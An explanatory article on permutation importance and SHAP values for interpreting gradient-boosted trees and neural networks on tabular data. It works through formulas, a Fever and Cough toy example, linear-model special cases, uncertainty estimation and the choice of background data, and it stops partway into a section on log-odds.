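# Permutation Importance and SHAP Values for Interpreting Neural Networks and Gradient-Boosted Trees

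## Feature importance in models of tabular data

Feature importance scores measure how much each input matters to a predictive model. Permutation importance and SHAP values are two widely used scores, and both apply to models trained on tables. Each row of the table is one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant. The columns that the model takes as input, such as age, income or blood pressure, are its features. Another column, the target, records the outcome that the model should predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted or whether the patient died within five years.

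Lending shows why people want feature importance scores. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54.12% of European banks used artificial intelligence to assess creditworthiness as of November 2024. The paper adds that logistic regression and related methods still dominate the modelling of loan defaults, mainly because people can interpret them.

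### From a row to a prediction

A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, then adds up the products and a constant. If the coefficient of age in a model of yearly medical costs is 40 dollars, one more year of age adds 40 dollars to the prediction, whatever the other columns contain. In logistic regression, the version for yes-or-no targets, one more unit of a feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β with the other features held constant, so a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of, for example, loan default. Coefficients depend on units (income in dollars gets a coefficient a thousand times smaller than income in thousands of dollars), but together with the constant they fully specify the model. But a weighted sum cannot represent an effect of income that flattens out above some level, or one that exists only for applicants with missed payments,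 unless the analyst builds extra columns for it.

Gradient-boosted trees can represent such patterns without that help. Their building block is the decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. One test might compare income with 30,000 dollars, and the next, for rows below that line, might check for missed payments. Each row ends in one leaf of the tree, and the leaf holds a number, in the simplest case the average target of the training rows that ended there. Boosting adds many such trees together. The procedure starts from a constant guess, computes the error on every training row, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the guess, and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. In a default model the error of a row is its outcome, 1 or 0, minus the probability that the trees so far give it. The final prediction is a plain sum:

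ŷ(x) = c + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here c is the starting guess and f_k(x) is the contribution of the leaf that row x reaches in tree k. For yes-or-no targets, the sum is in log-odds, and the logistic function converts it into a probability. The best-known libraries for gradient-boosted trees are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) credits them with ways to handle missing values and categories and with training fast enough for large tables.

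A neural network also begins with weighted sums. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the features by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of each layer become the inputs of the next, and a final unit combines the last layer's outputs into the prediction. Training makes many passes through the data, adjusting all the weights and constants in small steps that move toward lower error. Even a small network with 20 features and two layers of 100 units has 12,301 weights and constants.

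Neither a gradient-boosted ensemble nor a neural network has a single coefficient for a feature such as income. In a boosted ensemble, income may appear in hundreds of trees, with a different threshold each time and often below a split on another feature, so its effect depends on the rest of the row. In a network, every unit in the first layer combines income with the other features, and later layers combine the results again. The XGBoost library has built-in importance scores, including gain, the improvement in fit from splits on a feature, and frequency, the number of such splits. Schwartz and colleagues find these scores insufficient because they don't show whether a higher feature value raises or lowers the prediction, or how the model would behave without the feature.

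Boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data for decades, but that has begun to change. Tabular foundation models are large networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. They now lead the standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which builds such models. The report also shows tuned conventional networks still leading on large datasets and on tasks where the model must predict for new groups or later dates. Jiang and colleagues compared boosted trees, ordinary networks and an earlier foundation model on 3,030 datasets and found that none dominated. Permutation importance and the general form of SHAP also work on the newer models, because they need only a model's inputs and outputs and, for permutation importance, the true outcomes.

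### Error, test data and correlation

A loss function turns a prediction and the true outcome into a penalty. For numeric targets the usual choice is squared error, which gives a penalty of 100 when the prediction is 80 and the true value is 70. For yes-or-no targets it is often log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The log loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. A model's error on a dataset is its average loss over the rows.

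Any importance score computed from test error depends on which rows the analyst holds out as test data. Analysts hold out rows because a flexible model can nearly memorise its training data, the rows used to fit its trees or weights, so its error there is a poor guide to its error on new cases. Which rows they should hold out depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people who work on the same financial transactions. One looks for fraud in past records and can hold out rows at random. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and must hold out the latest transactions, because a random split would overstate how well the model will perform in use.

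Two features are correlated when their values move together. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can miss a relationship entirely. For example, a variable X with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero has zero correlation with its square, even though X determines the square exactly (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*). Writers on feature importance often use "correlated" for any dependence, straight or curved, and dependence in this broader sense makes importance scores hard to interpret.

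When features depend on each other, a feature's marginal and conditional distributions also differ. Suppose half of 1,000 adult patients are women, and 40 of the women are pregnant. The marginal distribution of pregnancy ignores every other column, so it is 4% yes and 96% no. The conditional distribution takes other columns into account. Given sex, it is 8% yes among the women and 0% among the men. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that refilling the pregnancy column with draws from the marginal distribution will create pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Permutation importance and SHAP both replace feature values at some step, so both require a choice between the two distributions.

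### One prediction or the whole dataset

Local importance is how much a feature affects a single prediction, such as income's effect on the decision to refuse one applicant. Global importance is how much the feature affects the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ widely for the same feature. A flag for a rare genetic disorder may determine the risk estimate for the one patient in a thousand who has it but barely affect the model's overall error. An analyst can turn local scores into a global one by averaging their absolute values over many rows. If the scores kept their signs, +10 for one patient would cancel −10 for another.

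### Three questions behind the word "importance"

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) describes a data scientist who trains a model on 731 days of bike rentals and then applies two importance methods. One is permutation importance, and the other retrains the model without a feature and records the rise in error. Both methods rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders. She cannot tell which feature matters most, partly because "importance" can mean several things.

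Someone interpreting a model may want to know which features it relies on. This depends only on the fitted function, and specifically on whether its output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A refused loan applicant would want to know this because the bank's model made the decision, and a feature that the model never uses cannot have counted against anyone. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of explanation "true to the model".

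She may instead use the model only as a tool for learning what information the data hold about the target. Chen and colleagues give the example of biologists who search gene measurements for those that govern a cancer's response to a drug. Many different models might fit such data equally well, and the quirks of any one of them don't matter for this purpose. This question has two versions, which Ewald and colleagues illustrate with a doctor and a panel of biomarkers. The doctor can ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, or which ones still add information once all the others are known and so are worth the cost of measuring. The two answers can differ. If two biomarkers associated with the disease are nearly identical, neither adds much once the other is known. A feature can also be unassociated with the target on its own but informative alongside another. For example,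 if the target is 1 when exactly one of two tossed coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it.

Duplicate columns show just as clearly that a feature's importance to the model can differ from its importance in the data. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, features X₁ and X₂ are identical and the model predicts ½X₁ + ½X₂. The model relies on both columns, but either one could be deleted without losing information.

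An analyst may also want to know what would happen if somebody changed the feature. This is a causal question, and she can't answer it from a model's accuracy or its formula. If salt intake affects stroke risk only through blood pressure, then salt adds no information about strokes to a table that includes blood pressure. A good model could ignore salt, even though cutting it would still prevent some strokes. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain of this form to show that a feature can be causally important and statistically redundant. Their simulations also cover the reverse, where an unrecorded cause affects both the features and the outcome. For example, in a table on lung cancer with no column for smoking, carrying a lighter would improve the prediction, but taking lighters away would not prevent any cases.

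If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, as in a drug trial, the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on it. Most tables from banks and hospitals do not come from such experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction among features, identifies mistaking these splits for causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

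### The two tools

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the rows and measures how much the trained model's error rises. It yields one global score per feature and requires the true outcomes to compute the error. A hospital could use it to find out which laboratory tests affect the accuracy of its mortality-risk model.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction among the features. The resulting scores are local, but their average absolute value over a dataset serves as a global score. Ewald and colleagues note that this global score does not take the true outcomes into account. Credit scoring is a natural use for SHAP because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. In *On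 Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) observe that scores for individual predictions can identify the largest factor.

### A worked example: Fever and Cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents two models small enough to calculate permutation importance and SHAP values by hand. Each model uses two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough, to predict a risk score for some disease. The four possible combinations of Fever and Cough are equally common among patients.

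| Fever | Cough | Output of Model A | Output of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |
| Average | | 20 | 25 |

Model A gives a score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B is Model A with 10 points added whenever Cough is present. Each is a single decision tree; Model A tests Fever first and Model B tests Cough first. Lundberg and colleagues also assume that every patient's true risk equals the model's output, so both models start with zero error. Because all four combinations of Fever and Cough are equally common, the two features are independent, and their marginal and conditional distributions are the same. For the patient with both symptoms, SHAP has to divide the difference between the model's output and its average, which is 60 points for Model A and 65 for Model B.

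In Model A the two symptoms play identical roles. In Model B, Cough has the larger effect. It raises the output by 10 points in a patient without a fever and by 90 in a patient with one, whereas Fever adds nothing without a cough and 80 points with one. Yet gain and split counts, the built-in scores of the tree libraries, both rank Fever above Cough in Model B. Lundberg and colleagues designed the two models to show that a feature's score can fall even as a model comes to depend on it more, a fault they call inconsistency.

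## How permutation importance works

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of a widely used Python library for machine learning, sets out permutation importance step by step. In terms of error, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the trained model's error on a table with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one column, for example income, so that each row receives the income of a randomly chosen row. Leave the target and all other columns alone.
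3. Run the same model on the altered table, without retraining it, and compute the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

As a formula, the importance of feature j is

PI_j = (1/K) Σₖ E_{j,k} − E₀

Here E₀ is the error on the intact table, E_{j,k} is the error after the k-th shuffle of column j, and K is the number of shuffles. For metrics where higher is better, such as accuracy, the analyst reverses the subtraction so that a useful feature still gets a positive number.

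Shuffling a column keeps the same set of values but breaks their connection to the target and to the other features. A feature that the model never uses scores exactly zero, because no prediction changes. A feature that the model uses but that carries no information scores close to zero on test data, and sometimes slightly below zero if the shuffled values happen to fit better than the real ones.

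### Breiman's random forests

Leo Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced permutation importance for random forests, models in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree trains on its own random sample of rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the rows in the table. These out-of-bag rows can serve as the tree's test data.

For each tree, Breiman shuffled a feature's values among the out-of-bag rows, which the tree had not trained on, then ran those rows down the tree and saved its votes. Once all the trees were built, the most common of each row's saved votes became the forest's prediction. The feature's importance was the percentage increase in wrong predictions compared with the out-of-bag predictions made without shuffling. This required only one run of the forest and no separate test set.

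In one example, Breiman predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. In a forest of 1,000 trees, shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. When he ran the forest again with that vote as the only feature, the test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

The out-of-bag version does not work for gradient-boosted trees, because each tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones and has no usable prediction of its own. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) describes a version that shuffles the inputs of the whole model instead of the inputs of each tree, so it works for any model. Most software now uses this version.

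### Fever and Cough

In the Fever and Cough example, both models have zero error before shuffling, so under squared loss a symptom's importance is the error after that symptom is shuffled.

Model A outputs 80 only for patients with both symptoms, so shuffling Fever doesn't change the output for the half of patients without a cough. For the other half, the shuffled value differs from the real one half the time. When it differs, the model outputs 0 instead of 80, or 80 instead of 0, which is a squared error of 6,400. The importance of Fever is therefore ½ × ½ × 6,400 = 1,600. Cough has the same importance by symmetry.

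In Model B, which adds 10 points for a cough, Fever still changes the output by 80 points, and only in patients with a cough, so it scores 1,600 again. A wrong value for Cough now produces a squared error of 10² = 100 in a patient without a fever and 90² = 8,100 in a patient with one, or 4,100 on average. Half the patients get a wrong value, so Cough scores 2,050. Unlike gain and split counts, permutation importance ranks Cough first in Model B, as Lundberg and colleagues report.

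| Squared error after shuffling | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fever only | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cough only | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Sum of the two scores | 3,200 | 3,650 |
| Both columns, independently | 2,400 | 2,850 |

The last two rows of the table do not match. Shuffling both columns of Model A makes the prediction unrelated to the true risk. The prediction and the true risk each equal 80 for a quarter of patients, so exactly one of them is 80 with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = ⅜, and the error is ⅜ × 6,400 = 2,400. The separate scores, however, add up to 3,200.

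The extra 800 comes from counting the interaction twice. Model A's output has a variance of 1,200, made up of 400 for the average effect of Fever, 400 for the average effect of Cough and 400 for the additional effect of having both. Shuffling either column destroys the combination, so each score includes the whole interaction. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. For a perfect predictor under squared loss, with independent features, a feature's permutation importance is twice its total index, which is the variance that remains on average once all the other features are fixed. Fever's total index in Model A is 400 + 400 = 800, so its permutation importance is 1,600. An analyst who turns permutation scores into percentages of their sum therefore divides by a number that counts some effects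 more than once.

### Linear models

In a linear model without interactions, permutation importance reduces to a short formula. Let the prediction be β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p, and let r be the residual, the true outcome minus the prediction. If shuffling replaces x_j by x_j′, the residual becomes r + β_j(x_j − x_j′). Its square is

r² + 2β_j r(x_j − x_j′) + β_j²(x_j − x_j′)²

The average of the first term is the original error, which the subtraction removes. The middle term averages to zero if the residuals are uncorrelated with x_j. Least squares guarantees this on the training data, and with independent features it also holds on new data if β_j is correct. In the last term, x_j and x_j′ are two independent draws from the same column, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. What remains is

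PI_j = 2β_j² Var(x_j)

Age has a coefficient of 40 dollars in the model of yearly medical costs. Suppose its standard deviation is 15 years. Its importance is then 2 × 40² × 15² = 720,000 squared dollars. Recording age in months would divide the coefficient by 12 and multiply the standard deviation by 12, leaving the importance unchanged. Unlike a coefficient, permutation importance does not depend on a feature's units.

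The factor of two arises because shuffling gives patients wrong ages, which adds more error than missing ages would. If the analyst gave every patient the average age instead, the error would rise by only β_j² Var(x_j). This also explains why importances can add up to more than the model's R², the share of the target's variance that it predicts. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes has an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients, but its four highest importances, measured as drops in R², add up to 0.524.

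Under squared loss, a feature with twice the effect gets four times the score. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that depends on features with equal spread and coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, and added one irrelevant feature. The feature with coefficient 1.5 should therefore score nine times as high as the one with 0.5. When the features were independent, random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 rows ranked them in the same order as a linear model did. Correlation between features left the linear model's ranking unchanged but altered the rankings from the forests and networks, which had to extrapolate to combinations of values that were rare or absent in training.

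### Choices that change the answer

The analyst can shuffle a feature's values in either the training data or the test data. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends test data in most cases, because the score depends on the model's error, and on training data a feature can look important only because the model overfitted to it. Fisher and colleagues show that training data can be good enough if the class of possible models is simple relative to the sample, but large boosted ensembles and neural networks are seldom that simple. The scikit-learn documentation recommends first checking the model's accuracy on unseen data, because a feature that is unimportant to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

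The choice of loss can matter as much. The diabetes example computes importance for the same model under three metrics. R² and mean squared error must rank the features identically, because R² is a rescaled squared error. Mean absolute percentage error happens to give the same order, but under it the average importance of sex no longer exceeds twice its standard deviation.

Larger disagreements are likely when one outcome is rare. If 1% of borrowers default and the model never gives anyone a default probability above one half, it always predicts no default and is 99% accurate. Its accuracy may stay at 99% however the analyst shuffles income, even if income moves the predicted probabilities from 1% to 30%. Shuffling income would still worsen the log loss. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a random forest program, Breiman and Adele Cutler stopped using the count of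 wrong answers as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class.

Some analysts divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. Fisher and colleagues call the ratio model reliance:

MR_j = (error with feature j shuffled) / (original error)

A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if the model treats a feature as raising the target when it actually lowers it. For a single model on a single dataset, the ratio and the difference rank features identically because the original error is the same for every feature. The two measures can disagree when comparing models. If shuffling income adds 10 to the error of each of two models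 whose original errors are 5 and 50, the differences are equal but the ratios are 3 and 1.2. The ratio also becomes unstable as the original error approaches zero. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, obtained very large ratios for a linear model that fitted simulated data almost perfectly, and in the Fever and Cough example the ratio is undefined.

Many models require categories to be one-hot encoded, which turns a column such as season into four yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes" in each row. scikit-learn's function shuffles each column it receives separately (*_permutation_importance.py*). If the seasons are equally common, shuffling the winter column alone leaves 3/16 of rows with no season and gives another 3/16 two seasons, so 37.5% of the rows are impossible. Applying the same shuffle to all four columns avoids this. Fisher and colleagues' definitions allow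 for such groups, each of which gets one score. Adding up the four separate scores would not give the group's score, for the same reason that the scores of Fever and Cough do not add up. Alternatively, the analyst can build the encoding into the model and shuffle the original season column.

### What repeated shuffles measure

A single shuffle can be very misleading in a small table. If there are four patients, one for each combination of Fever and Cough, shuffling Fever in Model A gives an error of 0, 1,600 or 3,200, each with probability one third, depending on where the two feverish values land. The average over many shuffles is 1,600. With 1,000 patients, again split equally among the combinations, the standard deviation is about 72 for the result of one shuffle and about 32 for the average of five shuffles, the default number in scikit-learn.

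Fisher and colleagues remove shuffling noise by combining each row with the feature's value from every other row. This is equivalent to averaging over all possible shuffles, excluding the cases where a row keeps its own value. That exclusion makes the estimate of the shuffled error unbiased.

More shuffles cannot correct for an unusual test sample. Even with unlimited shuffles, the score of Fever in Model A would have a standard error of about 51 in a random sample of 1,000 patients, because some samples contain more people with a cough than others. The standard deviation that scikit-learn reports is the spread of the scores from individual shuffles. It does not include this sampling noise, and it is not the standard error of the average score. In the diabetes example, the highest-scoring feature has an importance of 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050 over 30 shuffles. The standard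 error from shuffling is therefore about 0.050/√30 = 0.009, but the uncertainty from testing on one particular set of patients could be much larger.

Sampling noise is easy to estimate when the loss is an average over rows. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (2023), Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues compute the rise in loss for each test row, averaged over the shuffles. They divide the standard deviation of these rises by the square root of the number of rows to get the standard error of the importance, then use a t-distribution to calculate a confidence interval. This method does not work for metrics such as the area under the ROC curve, which compare rows with each other and so have no value for a single row.

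Such an interval applies only to the model at hand. Had the analyst drawn different training rows, she would have had a different model, with different importances. To include this retraining noise, Molnar and colleagues train the model again on m resampled versions of the data, compute the importance each time on the rows left out, and average the results. The usual variance of an average, s²/m, is too small here because the resampled training sets share many rows. They therefore use

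Var = (1/m + n_test/n_train) × s²

where s² is the variance of the importance across the m models, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows.

Molnar and colleagues tested this correction in simulations with 15 refits, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the average importance over all possible training sets 95% of the time. With 1,000 rows, a linear relationship and training sets drawn with replacement, uncorrected intervals contained it only 25% of the time for linear regression and 42% for random forests. The correction raised these figures to 68% and 90%. Coverage reached 95% when every refit used completely fresh data, which an analyst with one table doesn't have. Adding refits beyond about 20 hardly narrowed the intervals and made coverage worse. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits with the correction. Their intervals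 don't account for systematic error that all the refitted models share, such as the error from fitting a linear model to a curved relationship.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, found the same weakness in uncorrected intervals when using XGBoost. They also studied missing values, which analysts often fill in before training. In data on 1,599 red wines, they deleted 40% of the values at random and replaced them with column averages. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, fell drastically. In their simulations, filling each gap once generally made the intervals too narrow. Filling the gaps several times with different plausible values and pooling the results usually brought coverage closer to 95%.

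A significance test checks only whether a feature with no connection to the target could have scored this high by chance. *Permutation importance* (2010), a paper on models in the life sciences, proposes a test that shuffles the target column instead of a feature. The analyst trains a new model on the shuffled target, records every feature's importance, and repeats this with many shuffles. A feature's p-value is the share of these runs in which it scores at least as high as it did with the real target. Random forests are biased towards features with many categories, which motivated the test. Such features also tend to score high when the target is shuffled, so they need a higher real score to reach the same p-value. However, shuffling the target breaks its connection to every feature, so the test compares the real score with scores from data in which no feature is useful, rather than data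 in which only the feature being tested is useless.

### Cost

The basic procedure runs the model on the whole table once to measure the original error, and once more for every shuffle of every feature. With 20 features, five shuffles and 10,000 rows, the model makes 1,010,000 predictions. This number is proportional to the number of rows, so the analyst can reduce it by using a random subset of them. Extra metrics add little computation because they can reuse the predictions.

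The all-pairs version of Fisher and colleagues takes far more computation, at almost 100 million predictions per feature for 10,000 rows. For linear models, they derive a shortcut whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. For other models, they offer an estimate that splits the table in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves, which takes only one prediction per row. Confidence intervals that include retraining noise also take a lot of computation, because they require about 15 trained models. In the wine example, Golchian and Wright combined 15 refits with 40 ways of filling the gaps, for a total of 600 models.

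The procedure is the same for boosted trees and neural networks because it uses only their predictions. An analyst can therefore score both models using the same test rows, shuffles and loss, and compare how much each model relies on a feature in the same units.

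## How SHAP values divide a prediction among features

SHAP values apply a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing a joint profit. Suppose an owner and two workers run a workshop. The workshop earns nothing without the owner, and each worker adds 100 dollars a day when the owner is there. The three arrive one at a time, and each is credited with the profit that their arrival adds. If the owner arrives last, the owner gets all 200 dollars, but if the owner arrives first, each worker gets 100. Shapley removed this dependence on order by averaging each person's credit over all six possible orders. Each worker arrives after the owner in half of them, and so gets 50 dollars. On average, one worker is already there when the owner arrives, so the owner gets 100 dollars.

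For M players, write v(S) for the profit that a coalition S can make on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, this fraction is ⅓ for the empty coalition, ⅙ for each coalition of one, and ⅓ for the coalition of both other players.

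### From players to features

Statisticians first used the formula on whole models. The players were the predictors in a linear regression and the profit was R², according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought Shapley values to machine learning in 2010 and 2014, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. The approach became popular after Lundberg and Lee named it SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and published software for it.

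In SHAP the players are the features of one row x, and a coalition is a set of features whose values count as known. Lundberg and Lee define its value as the model's average prediction given those values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

With no features known, the model's expected prediction is its average prediction over the data, called the base value. With all features known, it is the model's actual prediction for the row.

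Most models cannot make a prediction when features are missing, so SHAP software fills them in with values from a reference dataset, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. When features are correlated, the SHAP values can depend considerably on whether the filled-in values come from the marginal distribution or the distribution conditional on the known features.

The formula needs the value of every coalition, and 20 features form 1,048,576 of them. Practical software therefore relies on shortcuts, such as TreeSHAP for tree models and Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP for neural networks. With two features there are only four coalitions, so the Fever and Cough models need no shortcut. For the patient with both symptoms, the coalition values are:

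| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and Cough | 80 | 90 |

Model A's average output for patients with a fever is 40, because half of them also have a cough. Fever adds 40 − 20 = 20 points if it comes first and 80 − 40 = 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Cough also gets 30 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the 60-point difference between the base value and the prediction.

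In Model B, Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which again averages 30. Cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, which averages 35. The two averages sum to 65, the difference between 90 and 25.

### The properties behind the formula

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the SHAP values add up to the prediction.
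- **Missingness:** a feature that is already missing from the row gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's SHAP value does not fall.

An older method for trees, by Ando Saabas, lacks consistency. At each split on the patient's path down the tree, it credits the tested feature with the resulting change in average output. Model A tests Fever first, so Fever gets 20 points and Cough gets 40. Model B tests Cough first, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40. The credit for Cough falls from 40 to 25, even though Model B is Model A with extra points for a cough. The SHAP value for Cough rises from 30 to 35.

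Lundberg and Lee adapt Peyton Young's 1985 theorem to conclude that only the Shapley formula has all three properties. Young's theorem also assumes symmetry, which means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. Without symmetry, the three properties as stated do not single out the Shapley formula, although Lundberg and Lee call the assumption redundant in their setting. For example, a rule that always adds Fever first and Cough second would give them 20 and 40 points in Model A, and 20 and 45 in Model B. This rule is locally accurate and consistent and gives nothing to missing features, but it gives two interchangeable symptoms different values in Model A.

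There is some evidence that people find symmetry natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree for Model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to Fever, which the tree tests first, and an even smaller group gave more to Cough.

Game theorists usually derive the Shapley value from a different list of axioms, which includes additivity. Under this axiom, if two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two games. Additivity is convenient for boosted trees, because a feature's SHAP value for the ensemble is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees.

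### What the prediction is compared with

Changing the background data can change the base value and every SHAP value, even when the model and the patient stay the same. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the base value is 0 if the background contains only patients with neither symptom. Neither symptom alone raises the output, so each gets 40 of the 80 points. If the background instead contains only patients with a cough and no fever, Fever gets all 80 points and Cough gets none.

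Kumar and colleagues interpret a set of SHAP values as explaining why the model predicted f(x) rather than the average. They object that the average may not be a realistic alternative. For example, no patient in Model A has a score of 20.

Some analysts use a single reference row as the background, which requires only one prediction per coalition. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that choosing zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the scores. A row of zeros would compare a patient with someone whose age and blood pressure are both zero. A lender explaining a refusal might do better to use approved applicants as the background, because the rejected applicant presumably wants to know how she differs from them.

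### Linear models

In a linear model with independent features, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Before feature j is known, the average prediction includes β_j times its mean, and afterwards it includes β_j x_j. No other term changes, so no averaging over orders is necessary:

φ_j = β_j (x_j − E[X_j])

In the model of yearly medical costs, the coefficient of age is 40 dollars. If the average patient is 50, age gets a SHAP value of +800 dollars for a 70-year-old and −800 for a 30-year-old. It gets zero for a 50-year-old, although one more year would still add 40 dollars to that patient's predicted costs. A SHAP value therefore measures the effect of a feature's distance from the background, and an analyst cannot tell from its sign whether raising the feature would raise the prediction.

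Mean absolute SHAP is then |β_j| times the feature's average distance from its mean. If age is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years, that distance is about 12 years and mean absolute SHAP is about 480 dollars. Tripling the coefficient would triple this score but multiply permutation importance under squared loss by nine.

### From single rows to the whole dataset

The four kinds of patient in the Fever and Cough example have these SHAP values:

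| Fever | Cough | Model A: Fever | Model A: Cough | Model B: Fever | Model B: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| yes | no | 10 | −30 | 10 | −35 |
| no | yes | −30 | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| no | no | −10 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Mean absolute SHAP ranks the symptoms equally in Model A and puts Cough first in Model B, as permutation importance does.

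A feature that moves every prediction by 10 points has the same average absolute SHAP value as one that moves only a tenth of them by 100. A summary plot shows the difference. It has one line per feature, with the highest global score at the top. Each line has one dot per row of data, placed at the feature's SHAP value and coloured from blue for low feature values to red for high ones.

Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a boosted model of mortality over 20 years, trained on 9,932 participants in an American health survey. Age was the most important feature, and its SHAP values rose smoothly from young to old. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people with high readings. Several features had long tails only to the right, which means that extreme values could raise the predicted risk a lot but not lower it much.

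A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In a model without interactions, rows with the same feature value have the same SHAP value, so the dots form a single curve. Vertical spread is a sign of interaction. In the mortality model, people with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values for it, and colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

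### Interaction values

A SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with a share of its interactions. Lundberg and colleagues separate the two with SHAP interaction values. For two features i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is what they add together beyond what each adds alone:

∇_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction value Φ_ij is a weighted sum over all such coalitions, with weights |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!). The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between the two features. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus the sum of its interaction values.

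For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 points, or 10 for each symptom. The main effects are therefore 20 each. In Model B, the interaction is also 20 points, and the main effects are 20 for Fever and 25 for Cough. The main effects are the same size for the other three patients, but negative where the symptom is absent. In the mortality model, the main effect of blood pressure had very little vertical spread, because its interaction with age accounted for most of the original spread.

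Pairwise interaction values can mislead when three features interact. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with a mean of zero. No feature has any effect by itself, but the interaction formula gives each one a main effect of minus one sixth of the prediction, because the pairwise terms overcount the three-way interaction.

### Log-odds and probability

For boosted models with yes-or-no targets, analysts often compute SHAP values in log-odds. *SHAP in Practice*, a textbook chapter on credit models, describes a lending procedure in which an applicant's SHAP values add up to the difference between her log-odds and the population mean.

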